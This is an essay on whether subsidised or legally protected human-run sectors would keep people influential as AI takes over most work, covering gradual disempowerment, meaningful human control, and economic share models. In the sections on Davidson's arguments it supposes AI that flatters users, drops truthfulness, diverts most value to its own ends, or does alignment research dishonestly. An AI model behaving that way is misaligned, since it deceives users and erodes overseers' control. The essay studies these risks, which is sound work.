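# Whether Shielded Human-Run Sectors Would Preserve Meaningful Human Influence

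## What a shielded human-run sector is and what it is hoped to do

A shielded human-run sector is a part of the economy in which people do most of the work and make the important decisions, and which survives because something protects it from cheaper AI-run competitors. Government services, nonprofits, cooperatives and licensed professions are the usual candidates. Supporters want such a sector to save jobs, and some also hope it would keep people in control of their societies after AI systems have taken over most other work. These supporters want to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

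Suppose a city has a publicly funded hospital, and AI-run clinics open around it that diagnose and prescribe for a fraction of the cost. The city council votes to keep the hospital open, with human doctors, nurses and managers, and covers its losses with taxes. Patients who want human care can still get it, and the staff keep their jobs. A separate and harder question is whether residents also have more say over their city than they would without the hospital.

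Utah has begun to permit some of what such clinics would do. Early in 2026 the state let a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, which only doctors could do until then (AP, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). A consultation with the AI is free, while a visit with a human physician costs $39 or the patient's insurance copay (Doctronic, *Quality Care in Seconds, Pricing That Makes Sense*). A physician must approve the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, random audits follow, and the software refers uncertain cases to a doctor (ICT&health, *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*). Officials say they want to reduce paperwork and don't want to replace physicians, but the state's medical board wants the pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). In October the state announced a one-year programme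 in which AI will examine patients and prescribe without direct human oversight, though only for mild-to-moderate acne (TechSpot, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*, 2026). By then four companies had pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

### Kinds of shield

An organisation is human-run if people do most of its work and make its important decisions. It is AI-run if AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions, whoever owns it, so a clinic with human shareholders can be AI-run. A hospital can use a lot of AI and stay human-run, but not if its doctors merely sign what the software has decided. That arrangement is best called nominal human operation, because the staff list looks the same as before.

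A shield is whatever lets a human-run organisation survive although an AI-run rival is cheaper. There are at least six kinds.

- A subsidy covers the difference in cost, as the council's money does for the hospital. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a stronger version for institutions that work on prevention: budgets that the constitution protects and that only a supermajority can change.
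- A legal monopoly reserves work for licensed people. American medicine has one. In June 2026 neither the Food and Drug Administration nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise, according to The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026).
- A ban keeps AI out of a field altogether. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, lists a ban on AI operations in critical sectors among the measures that voters might choose.
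- A contract binds a particular employer, for example a union agreement that forbids a port operator to automate its cranes.
- An endowment frees an organisation from having to match anyone's price. A university that pays its teachers out of investment income can ignore cheaper AI tuition for as long as the investments pay.
- Loyal customers pay more because a person did the work. They need some way of knowing that a person did, and *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) makes the case for building one. It also contains a warning that such a premium market may hold a lot of value and employ few people.

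These shields differ in who can remove them. A single legislature can quickly repeal a licensing law. Loyal customers can leave one by one, without any collective decision to end the shield. An endowment doesn't depend on voters or customers, but its income comes from the wider economy, which by assumption is increasingly AI-run.

The best-known current proposal comes from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. In an August 2026 essay, he called for a domain of "Human Reserved" work that machines could do but that society keeps for people. He compares it to a nature reserve, where a country could build roads but chooses not to. According to GeekWire, the idea came partly from watching the caregivers who looked after his father through Alzheimer's disease. Some work would stay human permanently, while other work would be protected for a time. *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged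 reprint of the essay, illustrates temporary protection with a 55-year-old construction worker who cannot reasonably retrain for elder care. Gates would also tax robots and AI tokens (the units of text by which AI companies meter use), because employers pay payroll tax on workers but can usually write off a robot immediately.

Gates said in Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) that in "a very extreme form" he can imagine reserving 40% of jobs for people at first, "but that's as high as I can get." He leaves open who would decide which jobs to reserve and how to stop companies from cheating.

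His reasons are mostly income, dignity and social connection. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* starts from a similar idea, that some jobs, such as teaching and care, build human relationships and should be done by people. Both are arguments about good work and good service, and neither depends on the claim that reserved jobs give people power, which needs a different argument.

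### Why human work might matter to human influence

That argument begins with *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared the same year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

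Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. They call the degree to which a system satisfies what people want its "alignment", and they apply the term to societies as well as to AI. People keep societies aligned explicitly when they vote, buy or refuse to buy, strike, boycott and regulate. Societies also stay aligned implicitly, because economies, states and cultures cannot function without human labour and thought, and so have to keep the people who supply these reasonably well fed, educated and willing.

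Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and because she has money, mainly from doing useful work herself. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century.

The state depends on people in a similar way. It needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work, as evidence that governments have less need to listen to their citizens when this dependence weakens. In culture, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

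AI that can do most work removes the implicit support and weakens the explicit support. Wages fall as a share of income, so consumers' choices count for less. Strikes lose their force when employers can use AI instead. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The effects also spread between systems, because firms can spend their profits from automation on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and so obtain laws that favour more automation. All of this can happen without any AI scheming, if firms and ministries respond to pressure from their competitors.

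David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, put the central idea more bluntly in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He said that states in the West have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument from economics, that society has less incentive to care about workers once factories and data centres matter more to production than workers do.

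Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. GDP rises, people receive transfers or dividends, and elections still take place, but more and more of the economy serves AI-driven activity, and politicians rely on AI for advice on what to legislate and even on what the law is. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which now produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties between tribes than before, yet remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems may outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets may stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive.

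The distinction matters for shielded sectors because the hospital could hire more doctors every year and treat its patients better than any hospital does today, while the city's doctors, patients and council all lose influence. The Indigenous comparison describes a similar situation.

How much of this to believe is disputed. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expresses great uncertainty about how likely these scenarios are. It gives several reasons for doubt: advanced AI may itself help people to solve the problem, AI that is not scheming may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and some futures in which benevolent AI is in charge may be good. Duvenaud is much more pessimistic, putting the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, though he thinks the most likely course combines some gradual disempowerment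 with a failure to control AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that dependence on AI does not necessarily produce disempowerment. People depend on electricity and still decide what to use it for. The weak point in the case made by Kulveit and colleagues is therefore the step from "institutions no longer need people" to "institutions no longer serve people". Rentier states make that step plausible but do not show that it is inevitable.

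Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose something like a shield. Their measures to prevent excessive AI influence include a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue, partly to redistribute money to people and partly "to subsidize human participation in key sectors". They do not list the sectors, and they expect limits on AI of this general type to serve mostly as stopgaps.

### The argument in five premises

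Supporters of shielded sectors seldom write their hope out as an argument. Written out, it needs five premises.

1. The sector stays large enough, relative to the AI-run economy, to matter.
2. Customers or public money keep sustaining it.
3. It can operate independently of inputs that AI-run firms control.
4. Rivals and politicians leave its shield in place.
5. Running it gives people influence beyond it.

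The conclusion is that people keep meaningful influence over their society as a whole even though AI does most of the work. Meaningful influence here means that people can knowingly and repeatedly change important outcomes against resistance.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Gates's 40% is a share of jobs, and a country that reserved that share for people could still get only a tiny part of its output from them if AI-run firms produced vastly more. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* supports the premise about demand, rejecting the prediction that almost no jobs would remain for people once AI outperforms them at everything. A hospital with no AI on its wards may still close within days if an AI-run distributor stops delivering its drugs. As for the shield, Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect human jobs and then find no workable way to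 do it.

The fifth premise extends the argument from the sector to society, and it is in some tension with the idea of a shield. People had implicit influence because institutions needed them, but a city could do without a subsidised hospital and save money. The hospital's doctors keep their posts because voters and legislators choose to keep them, so the sector depends on the explicit control it was supposed to support. This is not entirely circular, because if the law forbids AI medicine, doctors can still close the wards by striking, and they have real leverage for as long as the law lasts. Apart from leverage, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests that slow human institutions are worth their cost because deliberation is a skill that decays without use, and these institutions keep people able to govern.

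The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion about 33%. But the premises are probably not independent. If AI-run firms gain the political weight that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the subsidy and the licensing law are likely to disappear together, and if voters stay strong, both are likely to survive. This makes the chance that all five hold higher than the product of their separate chances, but it also means that if one fails, others probably will too.

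More modest conclusions need fewer premises. If the money and the shield last, people inside the sector keep jobs and wages even if no other premise holds. This is roughly what Gates asks for, and it is worth having. But a job is different from an income, which a state could also pay to people without work, and both are different from power. If the sector can also run without AI-run suppliers, it provides fallback capacity, meaning that people can keep an essential function going when AI systems fail or their owners withdraw them. This affects how bad the worst case is, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A small sector that can still treat patients or collect taxes by hand might be part of such a means.

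A small sector can also have influence. Two of the jobs that Gates mentioned to Axios, childcare and jury service, show the difference between size and influence. A country could reserve every childcare job for people and still leave the writing of its laws to machines. A jury has only a dozen people and costs very little, but the court has to take its verdict into account. For posts like jury service, the premise about size doesn't apply, and what matters is whether the people who hold them really decide.

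## What would count as meaningful human influence

Most adults get much of their influence through a job, though a juror's influence doesn't come from one. A job gives people an income, some decisions to make, and some ability to stop things they object to, because they can strike or quit. The job, the income, the decisions and the ability to stop things usually come together, so people easily mistake one for another.

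A job, an income, a say in decisions and power over outcomes often don't go together even now. A retired teacher has an income but no job. A bank clerk who reads out the software's verdict on a loan has a job and an income but decides nothing. Members of a planning committee do make decisions, but those decisions have little effect if the developer always wins on appeal. Striking dockers give up their wages and can close a port, though they have no say in its daily running. An economy in which AI does most of the work could separate the four much further, and a policy that protects one may do nothing for the rest.

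### Four conditions

Meaningful influence means being able to change outcomes that are important, and to do so knowingly, repeatedly and against resistance. An outsider could check each of these four conditions.

Human influence is meaningful only if the outcome would differ had people chosen differently. An auditor could test whether officials really control a stack of AI-drafted decisions by slipping in some drafts with serious errors and counting how many they send back. The condition applies to groups as well as individuals, since one ballot almost never decides a national election, but a hundred thousand changed ballots might. The difference also has to matter. Residents who can choose the colour of the fence around a data centre, but not whether to have the data centre, don't meet this second condition.

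People also have to understand the choice, though not everything behind it. Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or knowing every component of their infrastructure. A patient can choose between surgery and drugs without being able to perform the surgery.

False beliefs and borrowed judgements undermine understanding. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and describes how an assistant could lead someone astray. In its example, a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She might come to believe, wrongly, that the site is scrubland. She might know it is a forest but let the assistant persuade her to put economic need first, against her own values. Or she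 might ask it to write her public comment and submit one that misstates her view. The paper does not object to deference in itself, and it does not count every lost skill as disempowering. For example, someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

Influence also has to survive opposition. This is hard to judge when there is no conflict, because people who would lose a fight look the same as people who would win it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when history suggests that people would organise and fight. He may well be right that they would fight, but they could still lose. The best evidence of whether influence survives opposition comes from actual disputes, such as strikes, lawsuits and contested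 budgets.

Lastly, people have to be able to influence outcomes again later, and to reverse what they did before. Suppose a parliament votes to hand all future budgets to an AI system, with no way to take them back. Its members have made an enormous difference, perhaps with full understanding and against fierce resistance, but they have also ended their influence over budgets.

### Control, responsibility and recovery

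The most developed philosophical account of human control over machines comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that a person can be "in the loop" and still control very little, because she lacks information or can affect only the less important steps. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

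Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, and would still do so if the reasons or the facts were different. An image classifier failed this condition when it learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracing means that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understood the system well enough to bear responsibility for it.

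Tracking resembles the condition that outcomes differ when people choose differently, and tracing resembles the condition about understanding. But the account is meant to settle who is responsible, and people can remain responsible after they lose influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink, even though he was in no state to drive safely when it happened. The parliament that gave away its budgets would be responsible in the same sense for every budget that followed, even though it could not change any of them.

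Their account also sets few limits on whose reasons count. A system can satisfy tracking by following the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its operators, and it can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. They say the definition leaves open which reasons are relevant because that is a moral question. This works tolerably well for a drone or a tank, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that they developed the account for sharply bounded systems of this sort. It fits a society less well, because a society has no such boundary and its members have conflicting reasons.

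*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on later work by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci to distinguish reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send this draft now, from more distant ones. It observes that a system can follow the close reasons perfectly while failing the distant ones. A government could fail in the same way. Ministers might get exactly the drafts they asked for every day for ten years and still end up with a body of law that none of them would have chosen.

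Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, come closer to what a whole society needs. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway. Their account has four requirements:

- People can set goals and also re-set them.
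- They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They have enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans, as a heating system must cope with a blizzard as well as a mild day.
- The parts of the organisation pursue goals that fit together.

Resetting goals corresponds to being able to act again later, and capacity corresponds to holding out against opposition. Chin and colleagues also stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated material floods a court.

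Control is a stricter standard than influence because it requires reliably getting what one wants. Voters who throw out a government have changed something important, even if the next government disappoints them. But the definition of control is also looser in that a company, a state or even an AI system may be the one in control. A corporation could set and achieve its goals year after year while nobody inside it could alter them. Chin and colleagues therefore insist on specifying who is in control and at what level, and any claim that "humans" keep influence needs the same two details.

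Other definitions turn on whether people could get lost influence back. Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss. The Sienickis, whose definition of permanent disempowerment also depends on this, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is how much agency people have at a given time, on a notional scale from 0 to 1. The other is the probability that they avoid losing it permanently:

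Q = 1 − P(permanent loss of agency | a given hazardous process)

A country that suspends elections for two years of war has little agency during those years but may have a high Q. A country whose citizens still decide everything, but whose last engineers able to run the power grid without AI are retiring, has agency now but may have a low Q. Recoverability shows which losses are worst, but it is a poor test of present influence because nobody can observe permanence directly. As the Sienickis say, failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

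### Four hard cases

Suppose a district has two hundred theatres, all human-run and full every night, in a country where AI-run firms produce nearly everything else. The actors and directors have jobs and incomes, and they decide what to perform. Inside the theatres they meet all four conditions. But if an AI-run company wanted the land for a data centre, they would need a planning law, a sympathetic council or a large crowd of protesters to stop it, and full houses don't guarantee any of these. They would have little say over the city even though they control what happens on their stages.

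The best argument that shielded sectors such as theatres have more influence than this is that they can persuade people. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, one reader recalls that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostility to it, and that writers sometimes sincerely convinced aristocrats to give up power. The reader suspects, however, that the court put up with Voltaire because it could find no equally witty flatterer, and AI could supply one. Persuading an audience also gives a theatre influence only if the audience has some itself.

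In a second case, a ministry employs five thousand people who sign papers drafted by AI. By law no paper takes effect without a signature, so every outcome formally depends on a person, but the signers are likely not to understand what they sign. Chin and colleagues describe a similar failure at Starbucks Korea in May 2026. The company promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many Koreans took the slogan, which reportedly came from a generative AI tool, as mockery of the democracy movement. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval, but some signed without opening the attachments and none raised the history. Someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without sending it back for approval. Customers had no formal role, but they did change something by boycotting the company, which fired its chief executive.

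Ministry officials would need the time, information and skill to reject drafts, and they would need to be able to do so without ruining their careers. Requiring more signatures would not help. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that a person who supervises systems working far beyond human speed and scale may have no effect on them. Chin and colleagues would therefore let AI set low-level operational goals, which people can check quickly, but only advise on strategic ones. If the minister sets the strategy and the AI follows it faithfully, she has real influence even though her staff have none.

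A missile crew of three is at the other extreme. They do almost none of the country's work and earn a trivial sum, but if a launch cannot go ahead without them, their refusal changes one of the most important outcomes there is. Their influence can still easily become nominal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention operators who press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Military practice often requires only that someone be "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics find this standard far too loose, since the operator may have little time, partial information and a display that steers her towards one answer. A commander may also be able to replace the crew within the hour, in which case refusal only delays the launch. Vetoes differ greatly in how well they withstand such pressure, and even a secure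 one only lets the crew prevent a launch, not choose the country's defence policy.

The last case is a country whose citizens live well on a dividend from AI-run firms and have no jobs. They vote, and firms respond to what they buy. Whether they have meaningful influence depends on what happens when the government or the firms want to pay less. Another comment on Davidson's essay explains the danger that a worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Citizens without jobs cannot strike, so they depend on ballots and courts. They have meaningful influence if these still work when powerful people oppose them. Otherwise, their comfort depends on someone else choosing to maintain it.

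Davidson suggests a sturdier arrangement, in which the state gives everyone money from taxes on AI, legally requires them to invest it and lets them draw only the yearly interest. Their income would then not depend on a yearly decision to redistribute, though they would still need a state that enforced their property rights.

### Influence without human operation

None of the four conditions requires people to do the work. Davidson builds a strong objection on this point, and if he is right, a human-run sector may be unnecessary. He grants that human wages will disappear, but he argues that some people will own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition among easily copied AI workers may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left at more than half. People with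 most of the money will dominate demand for culture, so AI-made culture will have to please them. Heads of state and company leaders will keep their formal powers and can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose them. Davidson also doubts that competition would force these leaders to give up control.

He then questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be better in each respect. Handing over decisions might even increase people's effective control of their situation, so refusing to do so could be "a grave mistake". He thinks AI should not be kept from replacing people once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned.

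Much of this is compatible with the definition. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a shepherd does not command each sheep but keeps meaningful control of the flock through the dog. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* similarly interprets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as basing control more on a system's alignment with people's reasons than on direct causal command. An owner can meet all four conditions without doing any work if her AI agent tells her the truth, follows her instructions and accepts dismissal, but people lose their influence when they can no longer revoke the delegation.

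Matthew Barnett, in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggested that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, and compared it with the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. He is arguing that influence matters less than people think, which is no reason to expect them to keep it.

The most direct reply to Davidson is that his argument needs reliable alignment, as he acknowledges. He sketches a scenario without it, in which about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell AI that does well wherever people can check it. Customers prefer to be flattered, so companies gradually stop offering AI that is truthful on awkward subjects. Eventually an owner has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had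 expected, but still thinks it unlikely. He expects partly aligned AI to be an unstable stage, because millions of fast AI researchers would soon improve alignment further. That holds only if those researchers do the work honestly, which is in doubt when they are only partly aligned themselves.

Sharma and colleagues offer some evidence on the preference for flattery. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The study covers one company's consumer product and mostly measures potential harm, and the ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to defer. Still, if ordinary users reward such answers, companies have a reason to supply them, and politicians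 and executives may reward them too.

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson with a different worry, about whom government AI would serve. If it serves the state as an institution, he argues, officials will end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. His example of office without power is the British crown: the tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over it. Another reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II lost his throne. The example shows that office and power can separate, but it is weak evidence that this would happen gradually. Davidson asked in return why officials would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. That is a fair question about any single official, but some people might see the problem coming and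 accept it. A further comment imagines a leader who settles for being rich and powerful for a hundred years and lets AI take over afterwards. Such a leader would have influence now but would give up the ability to use it later.

The most important reply for shielded sectors is that Davidson's argument applies only to people who own a lot of capital or hold high office. He accepts that only a small fraction of people would earn significant income from capital, that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they didn't need, and that power could become extremely concentrated without anyone setting out to seize it. He claims that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than one in which alignment succeeds and everyone loses power anyway. If power did become that concentrated, humanity would remain in control only in the sense that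 some people would, and most people would have as little influence as if AI had taken over.

The best argument for human staff then becomes that they can refuse orders. Someone who owns an obedient AI bureaucracy and an AI army has no soldiers or officials who might do so. This would be a reason to employ people even if AI did every task better and served its owner perfectly. It applies only to posts where refusal can stop something, and only while the staff understand what they are signing. Theatres would not qualify, and neither would the ministry described above. Wide ownership of capital would also address this danger, but owners of small stakes would still need courts and officials to enforce their claims against owners of large ones.

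## How fast a protected sector shrinks relative to an AI-run economy

A human-run sector can grow every year and still become a small part of the economy. A hospital can hire more nurses or organise their shifts better, but it can't double its staff every few years, because a country has only so many people. AI-run clinics can add chips and robots as long as someone pays for them. Whether the human-run sector stays large enough to matter therefore depends on how much faster the AI-run part grows and on what happens to prices.

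### The share at constant prices

Suppose the human-run sector starts with a share s of all spending and grows at a continuous rate h, while the AI-run part grows at a faster rate m. After t years, the size of the human-run sector relative to the AI-run part is

ratio = s/(1 − s) × exp(−(m − h) × t)

The sector's share of the whole economy is ratio/(1 + ratio).

Suppose a human-run sector starts at 30% of the economy and grows 1% a year while the AI-run remainder grows 10%. After 20 years the human-run sector produces 22% more than it did at the start, but the AI-run part produces 7.4 times as much, so the human-run share has fallen to 6.6%. After 40 years the share is 1.2%, although the sector is about 50% larger than at the start. China's state plan shrank as a share of the economy in much the same way after the government froze its size in the 1980s and let markets grow around it.

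The ratio of the protected sector to the AI-run economy halves every 7.7 years, whatever the starting share. Shielding 60% of the economy instead of 30% would delay the same decline by about 14 years. Halving the gap between the growth rates would help more in the long run, because the ratio would take twice as long to halve. Over several decades, the growth gap matters more than which jobs are protected or how many, the questions that Gates and others who want to reserve work for people mostly discuss.

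### When prices move

Those figures use starting prices for everything. Goods that become abundant usually become cheap, so human-run services would become expensive by comparison. If their relative price rises enough, the sector can keep its share of spending while its share of physical output falls sharply.

How far the price rises depends on how readily buyers swap one kind of good for the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, e. If e is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of human-run services cuts the relative quantity bought by about 2%. If e is 0.5, the same rise cuts it by about 0.5%. When e is constant, the relative price is proportional to the relative quantity raised to the power −1/e. Spending is price times quantity, so relative spending is proportional to the relative quantity raised to the power (e − 1)/e.

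In the worked example, the relative quantity of human-run services falls to about a sixth in 20 years. The table shows the consequences for different values of e.

| | Relative price of human-run services after 20 years | Share of spending after 20 years | Share after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | unchanged | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| e = 2 | 2.5 times higher | 15% | 6.6% |
| e = 1 | 6 times higher | 30% | 30% |
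| e = 0.5 | 37 times higher | 72% | 94% |

When the elasticity of substitution, e, is 2, most patients accept an AI-run clinic once human doctors become expensive. The price of human care rises, but not enough to offset its smaller relative quantity, so its share of spending falls. When e is 0.5, patients who have all the cheap machine-made goods they want still want a human doctor, and they bid against each other for her time. This is the Baumol effect, in which services that are hard to automate take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

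Human work could keep a large share of the economy even if people have only a mild taste for it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines people who can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human work. They could live well without any human work. But once they own plenty of machine-made goods, doubling that amount adds almost nothing to their satisfaction, so they spend nearly all their extra money on human work. Trammell doubts that this will happen, partly because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make.

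An abundant good can lose its share of spending for decades and then start to gain it back. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Trammell and the economist Alex Imas for his podcast in 2026, observed that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillion-fold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But he added that by then Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better AI models had made computation more useful.

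Nobody knows which value of e is right for human-run services as a whole. In the same interview with Patel, Imas said that economists have no data on the elasticities that matter and need a "Manhattan Project for data". e probably differs between haircuts and tax returns.

The formula also assumes that customers pay the market price, but many shielded organisations don't charge one. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a government that provides free public services beside a market sector that keeps automating. In this model, the public sector's share of the economy depends on what the government decides to provide. Labour's share of all income is the average of its share in the two sectors, weighted by their size. Suppose wages make up 80% of the cost of public services and 10% of the cost of everything else. If public services are 30% of the economy, workers receive 31% of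 all income. If public services shrink to 6.6%, workers receive under 15%. A government could keep public services at 30% of the economy by spending more on them every year, as long as it can keep raising the money.

A low elasticity can also slow the AI-run part. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) combines human tasks with machine tasks and sets the elasticity between them below one. Each extra machine then adds less to output, which has a ceiling until more tasks are automated. The AI-run part of such an economy could not keep growing 10% a year just by accumulating capital, so the worked example fits best when AI firms hardly need people.

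### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens in that case. He assumes that AI systems can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, or "compute", and that the stock of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work,

work done = human labour + compute used/α

where α is the compute that it takes to replace one unit of human labour. A therapist's α may be enormous, because a machine may need a great deal of extra compute to make up for the lack of a human touch. But Restrepo assumes that it is finite, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked that touch.

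He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand if output is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. It includes food, energy, logistics, policing, national security and decision making. Supplementary work can stay the same size, at a bounded price, while the economy grows indefinitely. It may include the arts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and, he suspects, academic economics. He offers these lists only as illustrations.

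The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. Suppose people made all the deliveries and machines did everything else. The number of deliveries would stay roughly constant while other output multiplied, and their price would rise until it was worth using compute to make them. People might still drive vans, but machines would drive them too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because compute has more valuable uses elsewhere.

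This changes how people and machines combine. Before full automation, each makes the other more productive, so a growing stock of machines raises the value of workers. Afterwards their contributions simply add up:

output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of human labour) + supplementary human work

Each unit of compute produces output A, so total output grows as fast as compute does. A worker's wage is at most A times her compute-equivalent, which is the amount of compute needed to replace her in the hardest task she does. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because that compute could be used for something else, but it stops rising with the economy.

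Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero. Restrepo shows that it can't exceed the compute-equivalent of all human labour divided by the total of human and machine compute. He puts a human brain at roughly 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, today's computers together at 10^21, and the long-run potential at 10^54. At the top estimate, ten billion people supply 10^28, a negligible fraction of that potential. But by these figures, human brains still have thousands of times the compute of all existing computers, so the bound barely limits labour's share over the next few years.

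Restrepo then argues that workers as a group would not become poorer, and his proof relies on something much like a shielded sector. If a small group of workers moved into a zone without AI and produced things as people did before, they would earn their old wages. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently. So total wages must be at least as high as before. The proof covers only the total, and Restrepo expects sudden losses for some workers if automation arrives in jumps.

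Restrepo also notes that the zone needs land, energy and materials, and has to compete with the AI economy for them if they are scarce. This matters for real shielded sectors. He thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of these resources. That may be true of energy, but it is less obviously true of land in a particular city.

His wage cap assumes competition, so a law that reserved work for people could lift wages above it. His definitions suggest that the longer-term effect would depend on whether the reserved work is a bottleneck or supplementary. If it is a bottleneck, either growth stalls or the price of the work keeps rising, which gives everyone outside the profession a stronger reason each year to end the monopoly. If it is supplementary, the economy can grow without more of it, its price stays bounded, and its share of the economy goes to zero even if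 the law remains in force. The laws that are easiest to keep are therefore likely to protect work that the economy can do without.

In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian accept Restrepo's framework but question several of his conclusions. They doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, since spectators care about human struggle and achievement. This alone doesn't preserve labour's share of income because, as they point out, output can grow without bound even if AI can do only some tasks, provided that those tasks are enough to sustain growth.

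Their objection to how Restrepo treats demand helps supporters of a human-run sector more. He assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles both output and satisfaction. But consumers change what they buy as they get richer, and have moved towards healthcare, education and entertainment. They can also have enough of some goods, and they value others for being exclusive. Any of these could keep people spending money on human work for much longer than Restrepo's model allows.

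Thompson and colleagues are less optimistic than he is about workers' gains. His proof compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI firms could gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive what their work is worth. The proof would then fail, because it depends on competitive markets setting wages.

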